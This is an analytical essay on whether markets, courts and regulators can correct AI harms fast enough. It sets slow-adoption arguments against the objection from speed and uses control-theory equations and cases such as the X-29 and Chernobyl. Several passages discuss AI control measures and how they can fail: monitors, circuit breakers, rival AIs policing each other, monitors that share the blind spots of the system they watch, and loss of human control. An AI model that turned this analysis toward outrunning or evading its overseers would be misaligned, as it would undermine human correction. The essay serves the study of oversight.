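# Can human-speed correction contain AI that acts at machine speed?

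## The claim that markets and institutions will correct AI, and the objection from speed

Societies mostly control new technologies by reacting to them. A product injures people, the public finds out, and then customers leave, insurers raise premiums, courts award damages and regulators write rules. Meatpacking, mining and aviation all went through some version of this. Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do the same, so they see little need for special measures in advance. The main objection is that AI systems can work, and in some cases spread, much faster than people can notice a problem and act on it, so a remedy that would have worked early may be useless by the time people apply it.

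Both positions are about *corrective feedback*, a process of observing harm and acting to reduce it, where the size of the action depends on what is observed. For example, when someone smells smoke and calls the fire brigade, the dispatcher asks how bad it is and sends one engine or five, and the crew pours on water until the flames are out.

The *loop delay* is the time from the start of a harm to the moment a correction takes effect. For a fire brigade, it runs from the first flame to the first water. It has three parts. *Detection delay* lasts until someone able to respond knows that the harm is happening and what it is, which for a fire means until the dispatcher has heard the caller out. *Decision delay* is the time from then to choosing a response, and *action delay* is the time from that choice to its taking effect, which for a brigade is mostly driving. A brigade with a loop delay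 of fifteen minutes does well against a fire that takes two hours to destroy a house. If the fire takes only ten minutes, the same brigade starts spraying water after the house is destroyed.

### The case for self-correction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest recent statement of the claim that markets and institutions will correct AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but subject to the same frictions and kinds of control. They argue that markets and institutions punish the use of badly controlled AI, and that AI spreads slowly enough for the punishment to work.

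Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the market punishes poor control. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write, so firms have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. They leave Tesla's case open. They believe that safety caused success here rather than merely accompanied it. Four companies are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear enough, because a crash can be tied to a date, a place and a manufacturer, and a regulator can take a licence away.

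They do not expect markets to manage this unaided. Garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all competed by skimping on safety because other people bore the cost. This ended when regulation pushed the cost back onto the firms through inspections, liability or labelling. Their own counterexample is social media, where algorithms, a kind of AI, choose what people see. They concede that market forces there arguably failed to align revenue with public benefit, and that regulators were slow to act. One reason they give is that social ills are hard to trace to a particular feed. Detecting a harm includes knowing what it is, and researchers still dispute the effects, so the detection delay in this case has lasted for years.

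The argument about pace concerns adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision of individuals and firms to use them, and the wider diffusion that comes as organisations, habits and laws change. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign whole plants around it. For generative AI, they cite a survey from August 2024, now more than two years old, in which 40% of US adults used the technology but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

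They find that adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely for safety reasons. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

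Slow adoption helps by slowing the harm, even though it doesn't make institutions any quicker. If a faulty tool reaches hospitals at a steady rate over ten years, an investigation that takes three years can still keep it out of 70% of them. If every hospital installs the tool in the first month, the same investigation will finish too late to keep it out of any of them.

Some systems do run at machine speed, and for these Narayanan and Kapoor have a different answer. They say that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. They recommend the same approach for AI, with monitoring that brings in a human when a system behaves unexpectedly and circuit breakers that stop it once it crosses a safety threshold. A circuit breaker is a *pre-set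 halt*, a stop whose trigger is chosen in advance so that nobody has to decide during the event. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim, because a pre-set halt works only if somebody foresaw enough of the danger to build it, while customers and courts can punish even a failure that nobody foresaw.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated the argument several times, and its limits have become clearer. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effect on society, with many places to intervene. They were answering, among others, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who treats *recursive self-improvement* (AI that builds better AI) as the central point in dispute. They replied that the important limits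 on AI lie outside it, in organisations, laws and the physical world, so a better design cannot remove them. They also warned against confusing availability with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

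Kapoor and Narayanan made a larger concession in 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson had called their original essay one of the best things written about AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong, pointing to computer attacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight Institute published in May, they note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. This is the most important point in the exchange for the question of speed, because slow adoption limits the harms that reach people through hospitals, banks and offices but does little to stop a malicious person with a capable model.

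For misuse of that kind, their case depends on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. They cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed unaided humans for years and which defenders adopted as core equipment. But they also recall that, for a time in the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They acknowledge that governments' efforts on resilience have so far been underwhelming.

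The most recent qualification concerns AI research itself, where the best-known defender of the slow-adoption argument now names a case in which he would not rely on it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote of July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Two months later he wrote that the human bottleneck in AI development is good and essential for staying in control, and that control could break down if self-improvement became fully autonomous. He thought such self-improvement was a more important and more tractable target for regulation than thresholds on computing power.

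### Rival AIs as mutual checks

David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in physics, agrees that people will be too slow to correct AI. "Soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs," he writes in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He therefore proposes making AIs compete and inform on one another.

Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, proposes holding AI accountable through rivalry, as human contests with rules and referees do in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He sets conditions for extending this method to machines. The most capable AIs must be separate individuals, because they cannot be rivals if one corporation or government controls them or if they have merged into a single mass. They must also gain something by exposing a rival's faults, and he suggests memory and processor space as rewards. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating artificial intelligence*,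 still wants AIs diverse enough to hold each other accountable.

*Friendlier AI through politics*, an early reply on the forum LessWrong, identified the weak point. The rival AIs Brin imagines compete politely and under civil rules. But AIs that do so already refrain from using force on each other, and someone must have built that restraint into them. Having AIs check each other therefore requires much of the safety it is meant to provide. Delay is also a problem. An AI informer can shorten the detection delay to almost nothing, but if a human court must then weigh the accusation, the decision delay is as long as before. To remove that delay too, people would have to let the AIs punish each other.

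Incentives could still restrain some AI systems. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observes that incentives keep even quite evil people from doing much harm most of the time, because doing harm is not in their interest. She infers that AI systems with imperfect values might also behave acceptably in the right surroundings, though she suspects that the range of values for which this works shrinks as the agents grow more capable. Incentives also depend on timing, because a penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects it to arrive while it still matters.

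### The objection from speed

The objection from speed is older than almost all of the technology it now concerns. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* had named the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised it in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes a popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that a machine must therefore stay under their control. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but he worried that the machine may have finished its task long before anyone understands how it works, when criticism is no longer of any use.

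Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action." To avert a disaster, people need both the power to change the machine's course and the information that shows a change is due. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch cannot use it to prevent harm without learning in time that it is needed.

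His best illustration is a bottle factory whose program maximises production and takes no account of sales. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing malfunctions, the off switch works the whole time, and deciding to use it would take a minute. The six-month delay is almost entirely the time the owner takes to notice the problem.

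The factory is not especially fast, either. A foreman could probably count the bottles as they leave the line. The owner fails because the stock uses up the firm's capital before the owner hears about it. This depends on the relative speed of production and bookkeeping, so it could also happen in a slower factory with slower bookkeeping. A modern firm would see the stock rising on a screen the same day, which is a fair reply to the example because it shows that engineers can shorten a detection delay. Wiener asked for something similar when he wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

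AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) gives the objection a modern form. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart begin with the stopping distance of a car, which includes the stretch it covers before the driver reacts. Perfect brakes do nothing about that stretch. The argument then has four steps:

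1. Progress in AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. The faster things change, the less people can steer them, because a choice that is better than random takes time. People lose the chance to notice problems while they are small, to adjust course and to prepare.
3. Events could come to move so fast that human involvement is negligible.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their standards.

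The claim about feedback in step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 raises a possibility without quantifying it. Step 4 is a much larger claim, but the objection does not need it, because the bottle manufacturer is ruined whatever happens to civilisation.

AI Impacts lists four things that "speed" might mean. The slow-adoption argument meets them very unequally.

| Meaning of "speed" | Reply from the slow-adoption argument |
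|---|---|
| AI systems act much faster than the human activity they replace | Few tasks need such speed; automatic tools and circuit breakers can cover those that do |
| New AI systems appear faster than earlier technologies of similar impact did | Mostly beside the point, since the harm comes with deployment |
| AI produces other technologies, such as weapons, faster than before | Experiments on people and organisations stay slow; against misuse, build resilience |
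| Technological change alters society faster than before | Organisations, habits and laws set the pace, and they are slow |

The reply depends directly on slow adoption only in the last row. Evidence about working hours or factory electrification is relevant there but almost irrelevant to the first row, where a single program may do its damage in an afternoon.

People's expectations of how fast AI will advance vary widely. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that each claim made by people who expect imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The view about pace is the one that matters for correction. One forecast he mentions is that a century of technological progress will happen in a decade. At that rate, thirty years' worth of change would happen while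 a law that takes three years to pass was still being made.

AI Impacts also lists five counterarguments, which bear on different parts of the argument. One is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, which would weaken step 1. Another is that deliberate steering may play no great part in the survival of civilisations, which undercuts step 4 but does not affect the bottle factory case. A third, that predicting the destruction of humanity requires a high burden of proof, also bears on extinction much more than on smaller disasters. The fourth, that the argument would condemn many technologies besides AI, is easy to answer. The argument does apply to them, to a degree that depends on the gap between how fast each does harm and how fast people respond. The strongest counterargument is that AI will speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as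 well as the risks themselves. If the risks and the response accelerate equally, the outcome need not change.

Speed also matters because institutions learn from early, smaller accidents, and learning takes calendar time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, argued in 2021 that if highly capable AI follows soon after the first serious warnings, those warnings will have less time to affect research and decisions. Governments regulated mines and steamboats after many accidents, and it is an open question how many accidents there would be time to learn from with AI.

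### Feedback that loses its force or direction

A similar worry does not depend on the objection from speed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden jump in what AI can do. All three now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because none of the three can run without human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and consumers have money mainly because someone will pay for their work. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century.

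If AI does the work instead, the existing forms of correction weaken. Strikes have little force when employers can replace the strikers with software, and people with hardly any money can achieve little through a boycott. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Some feedback continues, and may be very quick, but it promotes whatever the machine economy rewards. Kulveit and colleagues add that the failures reinforce each other, as firms that gain from replacing people use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

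This problem differs from Wiener's. If everything except people's reactions slowed down tenfold, the bottle manufacturer, who wanted to stop the line all along, would get the news in time to do so. Citizens whom nobody needs would be no better off, because they lack leverage, not time. The two problems can occur together. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outpace regulators, and think AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. But a faster regulator would solve only the problem of speed, and evidence that institutions still have power doesn't show that they are quick enough.

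### What each side has to show

The claim that "institutions have always adapted" describes how past institutions handled past harms, such as steamboat boilers that blew up one ship at a time. To apply it to AI, its defenders have to name a kind of harm and say how quickly it grows, how long correction takes, and how much of the damage done before then is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this. They allow that adoption might be so rapid that regulators could not intervene until it was too late, reported in 2025 that they had seen no such case in consequential tasks, and called the adoption rate a key metric to track. That metric is right for harms that depend on adoption, but it would miss an attack or a program that does its damage on the day it starts.

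The claim that AI is fast is incomplete in the same way. A model that writes a page in two seconds can contribute to a harm that takes ten years to build up, as the social media case suggests, and a very fast error does little damage if the operator can reverse it. Those who raise the objection must show that the harm develops faster than the response, and that no pre-set halt or faster automatic corrector could stop it. The strength of the response also matters, since a weak correction may never catch up and a drastic one based on outdated information can cause harm of its own.

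## When a delayed correction can hold a growing harm

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, shows exactly how fast a correction has to be. One of its oldest examples is the governor on a steam engine, in which two metal balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and a linkage closes the throttle. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, say this device helped make Watt's engine a success, but also warn that feedback can itself cause oscillation or runaway behaviour. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, applies the theory to companies and regulators and arrives at the objection from speed.

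The simplest equation that includes both growth and delay is

x'(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

x(t) is the amount of harm at time t, and x'(t) is how fast it is changing. The *growth rate* a is the fraction by which uncorrected harm grows per unit of time, so the doubling time is 0.693/a. The loop delay is τ. The *gain* k is how strongly the corrector responds to observed harm, so a gain of 0.2 per day means removing a fifth of the observed harm each day. The last term contains x(t−τ) because the correction that takes effect now is based on the harm one loop delay ago.

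Engineers call the arrangement stable if the harm eventually shrinks to zero. Because the correction responds to an out-of-date observation, it may *overshoot* before then, going past its target and causing harm of its own. In the equation, x then becomes negative.

### A harm that does not grow by itself

A shower that runs ten degrees too hot stays ten degrees too hot until someone turns the tap. A harm like this does not grow on its own, so a = 0 and the equation becomes x'(t) = −k·x(t−τ). If the water responded at once, any gain k would work. But if the cooler water takes ten seconds to arrive, an impatient person keeps turning the tap for those ten seconds and makes the water too cold.

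The product kτ measures the impatience. It is the share of the observed harm that the corrector sets out to remove within one loop delay, before any result comes back. To find where overshoot begins, look for a solution that decays steadily, x(t) = e^(−rt) with r above zero. Substituting this into the equation and cancelling leaves kτ = rτ·e^(−rτ). The right-hand side is largest when rτ = 1, where it equals 1/e, so a steady decay exists only if

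kτ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

With a higher gain, the harm swings past zero and back. To find whether the swings die out, look for one that keeps a constant size, x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets its pace. Substituting gives −ω·sin(ωt) = −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). Expanding the right-hand side and matching the sine and cosine parts yields cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = k, so the swings shrink if

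kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

and grow if kτ is larger. At this limit a full swing lasts four loop delays, and the corrector is always responding to the harm of a quarter-swing ago. The push is therefore strongest just as the harm passes through zero, which sends it out the other side.

Pilots call this effect pilot-induced oscillation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control I*, a lecture on human operators, attributes it to high gain combined with long delays. Very low gains are no better in practice, because they make the aircraft respond sluggishly. People track a target best with an intermediate gain.

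### A harm that grows

When a is above zero, a correction can also fail by being too weak, so the gain k has to exceed a. If k = a, the correction cancels the growth and the harm can stay at the same level for ever. If k is smaller, the harm grows.

It also has to stay below a ceiling. Looking again for a swing of constant size and matching the sine and cosine parts gives two equations:

a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ)

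Divide the equation for ω by the one for a and write θ for ωτ. The result is tan θ = θ/(aτ). Between 0 and π/2, the tangent of an angle is always larger than the angle itself, so a solution exists there only if aτ is less than 1. With no delay, any gain above a works, and as the delay lengthens the correction first fails at the point where this constant swing appears. The workable gains are therefore

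a < k < a/cos θ, provided that aτ < 1

As aτ rises towards 1, θ falls towards zero and the ceiling comes down until it meets the floor.

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, express the same result as a limit on the delay τ. For a given gain k, the correction works if τ < arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²) and fails if τ is longer. They prove that this limit is below 1/a whatever the gain, and remark that this had not been stated explicitly in the literature.

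A corrector who responds only to the latest observation cannot hold a growing harm if the loop delay is longer than 1/a, which equals 1.44 doubling times. Responding more strongly makes things worse, because a higher gain shortens the permitted delay. This limit makes precise an objection that Wiener raised in words, that beyond a certain delay, having a working off switch and intending to use it are not enough.

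Avoiding overshoot is harder still. If we look for a steady decay, as before, we get the condition kτ ≤ e^(aτ−1), which becomes kτ ≤ 1/e when a is zero.

### A harm that doubles every week

Suppose a harm doubles every seven days. Then a = 0.693/7, or about 0.099 per day, and the limit 1/a is about 10.1 days.

| Loop delay | Gains that work (per day) | Gains that work without overshoot (per day) |
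|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.099 to 1.51 | 0.099 to 0.406 |
| 5 days | 0.099 to 0.254 | 0.099 to 0.121 |
| 9 days | 0.099 to 0.117 | 0.0990 to 0.0997 |
| 10.1 days or more | none | none |

With a one-day delay, the strongest workable response is about fifteen times the weakest, so even a poor guess at the right strength will do. With a nine-day delay, the strongest is only 18% above the weakest. No regulator or security team knows the strength of its own response that precisely, so in practice they lose control well before the delay reaches 10.1 days. As a check, putting the ceilings of 0.254 and 0.117 back into the formula of Kunisch and Rodrigues recovers the delays of 5.0 and 9.0 days.

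The equation also has an exact solution, which gives a more direct check. If the harm starts at x₀ and no correction acts during the first loop delay, then

x(t) = x₀ · Σ (−k)ⁿ · (t − nτ)ⁿ/n! · e^(a(t−nτ))

where the sum runs over every whole number n, starting from zero, for which nτ is no greater than t. Each loop delay that passes adds one term. For a harm of 100 units and a delay of five days, three different gains lead to very different results:

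| Day | Gain 0.11 | Gain 0.20 | Gain 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| 10 | 179 | 105 | 23 |
| 15 | 170 | −15 | −181 |
| 20 | 154 | −89 | −144 |
| 25 | 137 | −74 | 136 |
| 30 | 120 | −6 | 268 |
| 35 | 106 | 48 | −1 |
| 40 | 93 | 50 | −337 |

The gain of 0.11 lies in the narrow range without overshoot, and it takes more than five weeks to bring the harm back to where it started. At 0.20 the harm is gone in just over two weeks, but the correction then does almost as much damage as the original problem before it settles. At 0.30, just above the ceiling, the correction looks the best of the three on day 10, when an observer would rank them in exactly the wrong order. By day 40 it has done over three times the original harm in the opposite direction, and the swings are still growing.

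The first five days are the same in every column, because no choice of gain affects what happens before the first correction.

### Predicting where the harm will be

The limit on aτ applies to a corrector who responds only to the amount of harm in the latest report. A good fire dispatcher does better by planning for the delay. If one room is burning and engines take fifteen minutes to arrive, the dispatcher sends enough for the fire expected by then, minus what the engines already on the way can handle.

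Kunisch and Rodrigues give the general method, in which the corrector predicts how large the harm will be when a correction ordered now takes effect. The corrector multiplies the current harm by e^(aτ), the growth over one loop delay, and subtracts the corrections already under way, including the growth that each of them prevents. It then applies the gain k to this prediction. If the prediction is right, the delay drops out of the equation after the initial wait, leaving x'(t) = (a − k)·x(t). Any gain above a then makes the harm shrink, however long the delay. *Feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation with delay boundary control* (2017) obtains such a result for a process resembling heat spreading along a rod.

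Holding a growing harm with a delayed correction depends on knowing the growth rate and the delay. Suppose a corrector with a loop delay of 28 days believes a harm is doubling weekly, which is a growth rate of 0.099 per day, when the true rate is 0.12. The corrector predicts that the harm will be 16 times as large when the correction arrives, but it will be almost 29 times as large. *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) considers errors in the assumed delay, and its stability guarantee covers only errors that are small enough.

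A corrector who does not know the delay at all faces a firmer limit. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report an earlier result by Middleton and colleagues on a single fixed controller that must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. If the controller is linear, meaning that twice the observed harm brings twice the response, and the harm grows exponentially at a single rate a, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a, or about 20 days for harm that doubles weekly. Prediction without knowledge of the delay therefore at most doubles the delay that the corrector can tolerate.

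Even perfect knowledge of a and τ leaves one cost, which comes from errors in measurement and from new disturbances. The worst-case ratio between the error that goes into the loop and the deviation that comes out is at least

e^(aτ) = 2^(loop delay/doubling time)

A disturbance that starts just after the latest observation grows for a full loop delay, τ, before any correction for it can take effect. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives a short proof that the system must therefore amplify some oscillating measurement errors by at least e^(aτ), where a is the rate at which an uncorrected disturbance grows. Let T be the ratio of the system's response to the measurement error that causes it, for errors that grow or oscillate at a given rate. Any controller that stabilises the system must make T exactly 1 for an error that grows at rate a. The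 delay contributes a factor of e^(−aτ) to T at that rate, so the rest of the loop must contribute e^(aτ). For a steady oscillation, the delay changes only the timing of the response, not its size, so T is as large as the contribution from the rest of the loop. By the maximum modulus principle, that contribution reaches at least e^(aτ) for some steady oscillation.

Anyone can test this by balancing a telescopic pointer at different lengths. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as the typical delay for a person balancing a stick while watching it. In their model, the tilt of a 1.5-metre stick grows at a rate of about 3.2 per second, so the delay makes errors at least 2.6 times as large. For a 37-centimetre stick, it makes them at least 6.7 times as large. Most people can balance the long stick but drop the short one, even though the short one looks easier.

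*Respect the Unstable* (Pates, Ferragut and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to contact tracing. Engineers usually want a peak amplification below 1.2 to 2. Staying under 2 requires a loop delay shorter than one doubling time, and staying under 1.2 requires one shorter than about a quarter of that time. In the paper's simulation, cases initially double every 3.5 days and tracers find 80% of the infected. With a delay of one day, tracing contains the outbreak. With two days, cases rise tenfold before they come under control, and with five days the epidemic looks much as it would with no tracing. Tracers in this model also lose control if they find fewer than two thirds of cases, even with no delay.

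A corrector who cannot predict well may do better with a strong, fixed response than with continual adjustments. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) compares two ways of using daily test reports. Mitigation adjusts restrictions continually to keep cases near a chosen path, and the paper concludes that delay, rapid growth and uncertainty can make it fail. Suppression imposes drastic restrictions once cases pass a threshold and keeps them in place. It can work if it is early and strong enough, because it makes the growth rate negative and does not rely on fine adjustments to out-of-date case counts.

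However, the threshold has to be low. In Casella's model of the Italian and French outbreaks, active cases peaked at 8 and 10 times their level when the authorities acted. Reported new cases kept growing exponentially for the whole measurement delay, even though the lockdown had already worked. A government that trusted those reports would have concluded it needed to do more.

### Limited capacity

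The equation so far puts no limit on the size of a correction. Real correctors have a *corrective capacity*, the largest correction they can make, however great the harm. A fire brigade has only so many engines, and a regulator has only so many inspectors.

Call the capacity U, in units of harm removed per day, and suppose that the corrector uses all of it from the moment the loop delay ends. By then an initial harm x₀ has grown to x₀·e^(aτ), and it is adding a·x₀·e^(aτ) per day. The harm shrinks only if U is larger than this. Solving for the delay gives

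τ < (1/a)·ln(U/(a·x₀))

If a harm of 100 units doubles weekly and correction can remove 50 units per day, the longest delay that still allows recovery is 16.4 days. With a capacity of 100 units per day, it is 23.4 days. Doubling the capacity adds exactly one doubling time, here a week, and each further week requires doubling it again. Spending on capacity therefore soon fails to keep up with delay, while halving the growth rate more than doubles the time available.

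Pates and colleagues find the same threshold for a tracing service, which can hold an outbreak only if the number of infected people is below the service's capacity divided by the growth rate. In their example, tracers can handle one person in a thousand at a time and the threshold is 2.5 infected people per thousand, so an outbreak that starts at 2 per thousand dies out and one that starts at 3 escapes. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (2020) calls such a regime "meta-stable" because it can look safe for months until one bad week overwhelms the tracers.

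False leads use up capacity too. In Uruguay, tracers had to follow about ten uninfected contacts for each infected one. When Pates and colleagues add these contacts to the model, the threshold falls from 2.5 infected people per thousand to 0.16. An AI monitor that raises ten false alarms for every real one would use up its human reviewers' capacity in the same way.

Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, points out in the published version of his 1989 lecture (Stein, 2003) that no corrector of limited strength can hold an unstable system against every disturbance. His gravest example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which destroyed itself in April 1986. At low power, more steam in this reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. While preparing a test, the operators had withdrawn all but six to eight of the control rods that damp the reaction, although the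 rules required at least thirty to stay in. When power began to rise, the control system drove in the three available banks of rods at full speed, which Stein calls "too little control authority, applied too slowly." Stein estimates that power was growing at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, so it was doubling in less than half a second.

The reactor had pre-set halts, but the operators had switched off the circuits that would have triggered an automatic shutdown. Stein believes that such a shutdown would still have saved the reactor quite late in the sequence. Stein also blames the designers for relying on written rules against running at low power when they could have built hardware to enforce them.

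### A fast computer inside the human loop

People who cannot react fast enough can put something faster between themselves and the process. The best-documented example in Stein's lecture is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. In most aircraft of its time, the nose tended to return to its course after a disturbance. On the X-29, the lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so any upward movement of the nose produced a force that pushed it up further. The designers accepted this because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speeds. At some lower speeds, however, a small error in pitch grew at a rate reaching 6 per second, which doubled it about every 0.12 seconds.

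With a human delay of 0.3 seconds, aτ for the X-29 is 1.8. An aircraft's motion involves more than one variable, so the one-variable equation's limit of 1 does not apply exactly. The bound on amplification does apply, so a pilot's errors would be amplified at least sixfold. Stein compared flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, and did not expect any pilot to manage it for long.

The solution was to nest one control loop inside another. The pilot chose where to point the nose, and computers held it there by reading the motion sensors and adjusting the control surfaces 80 times a second. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a person can make at most about two corrections per second, which is far too slow for an error that doubles every 0.12 seconds but fast enough to steer an aircraft that already holds its attitude. The human body uses the same arrangement. Leong and Doyle suggest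 looking at your hand while shaking your head, then shaking your hand while keeping your head still. The hand looks much more blurred the second time, although the same muscles move the eyes, because a fast reflex compensates for head movements while following a moving hand depends on slower vision.

The X-29's fast computers were barely enough to control it. Control was limited by what Stein calls *available bandwidth*, the fastest back-and-forth motion at which the whole loop still behaves as its designers assume. The aircraft's sensors were good up to about 120 radians per second and its hydraulics up to about 70, but the fuselage began to bend at about 40 (some six cycles per second), and the computers' sampling rate imposed a similar limit. Faster sensors would not have raised the available bandwidth, just as a faster alarm does little to shorten the loop delay when the decision or the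 action takes up most of it.

Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. For the X-29 the ratio was 40 to 6, or a little under seven. Stein could show from these two numbers, and from the frequency up to which the aircraft had to perform well (about 3 radians per second), that any controller would make errors at some frequencies at least 1.75 times as large. He didn't need to design a controller to show this. Several teams looked for one that met the normal military standards, but none succeeded, so the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. It then completed 374 test flights without an accident, which shows that a system with thin margins can work for years if people know the size of those margins.

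Other rules of thumb are less strict. In *Limitations and Conflicts*, a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, Johansson recommends a bandwidth of at least twice the growth rate and at most one divided by the delay, which together imply that aτ should be at most about 0.5. The quarter-of-a-doubling-time rule of Pates and colleagues implies about 0.18. All of these values are well below the theoretical limit of 1.

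Using an inner loop means depending on it. Engineers call a controller like the X-29's "flight critical", which Stein translates as "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." The pilot cannot take over, because the pilot cannot do the computer's job. A person supervising an AI system through an automatic monitor would depend on the monitor in the same way. If it failed, the system would go back to running at a speed the person cannot follow.

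Even very good electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation, so the usual protection is to run several controllers and let them vote. Surviving f failures by majority vote takes 2f + 1 controllers, because the f + 1 healthy ones can then outvote the f that failed. Three controllers can therefore survive one failure, and five can survive two.

This works as long as the channels fail separately. Identical channels share every design flaw, so when a situation exposes one, they all produce the same wrong output and voting can't detect the error. Stein calls these shared flaws "generic faults". The X-29 guarded against them with three backup channels that used analogue electronics and simpler control laws. The Airbus A320 has four channels that use two brands of processor, with software that separate teams wrote in different programming languages. But different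 channels give slightly different outputs even when they are all working properly, so the designers have to decide how large a difference counts as a failure, and a generous tolerance lets real faults through.

The Swedish Gripen fighter shows that duplication helps little against a design flaw. It also had three digital channels and three analogue backups. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 although, by the accounts Stein had seen, none of the control hardware had malfunctioned. The control laws commanded the aircraft's control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the resulting oscillations grew. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a Gripen crashed again for similar reasons in August 1993, and only the next redesign fixed the problem.

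An inner loop for AI could be a pre-set halt, a monitoring program or another AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the simpler kinds for tasks that really need machine speed, and Brin's rival AIs would be a more ambitious kind. The Gripen is a reason to ask, for each kind, what the monitor has in common with the system it watches. Two copies of the same model, or two models trained on much the same data, may well overlook the same thing, and adding a third copy would not help.

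### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes a single harm, measured by one number, that grows in proportion to its size. Many harms grow this way at first but later slow down, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect or a fraud runs out of victims. Other harms happen all at once. The growth rate a may also rise over time, for example if AI sped up its own development, and treating it as constant would then understate the danger.

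The loop delay also varies. People usually notice a large harm sooner than a small one, which helps the corrector, but a large number of reports can slow the office that has to read them. Those who cause the harm may change their behaviour in response to the corrector, as the simulated agents in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) do.

Perhaps the most important omission is that many corrections remove a cause for good. The term k·x(t−τ) fades when the reports improve, but a product recall or a software repair does not. Such a correction carries less risk of a long series of swings, and its success depends mainly on how much harm occurs before it arrives and whether it is large enough. Because of these simplifications, the formulas can't forecast a particular case to the day, but they do show which measurements matter and roughly at what values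 trouble begins.

### Three tests for the cases

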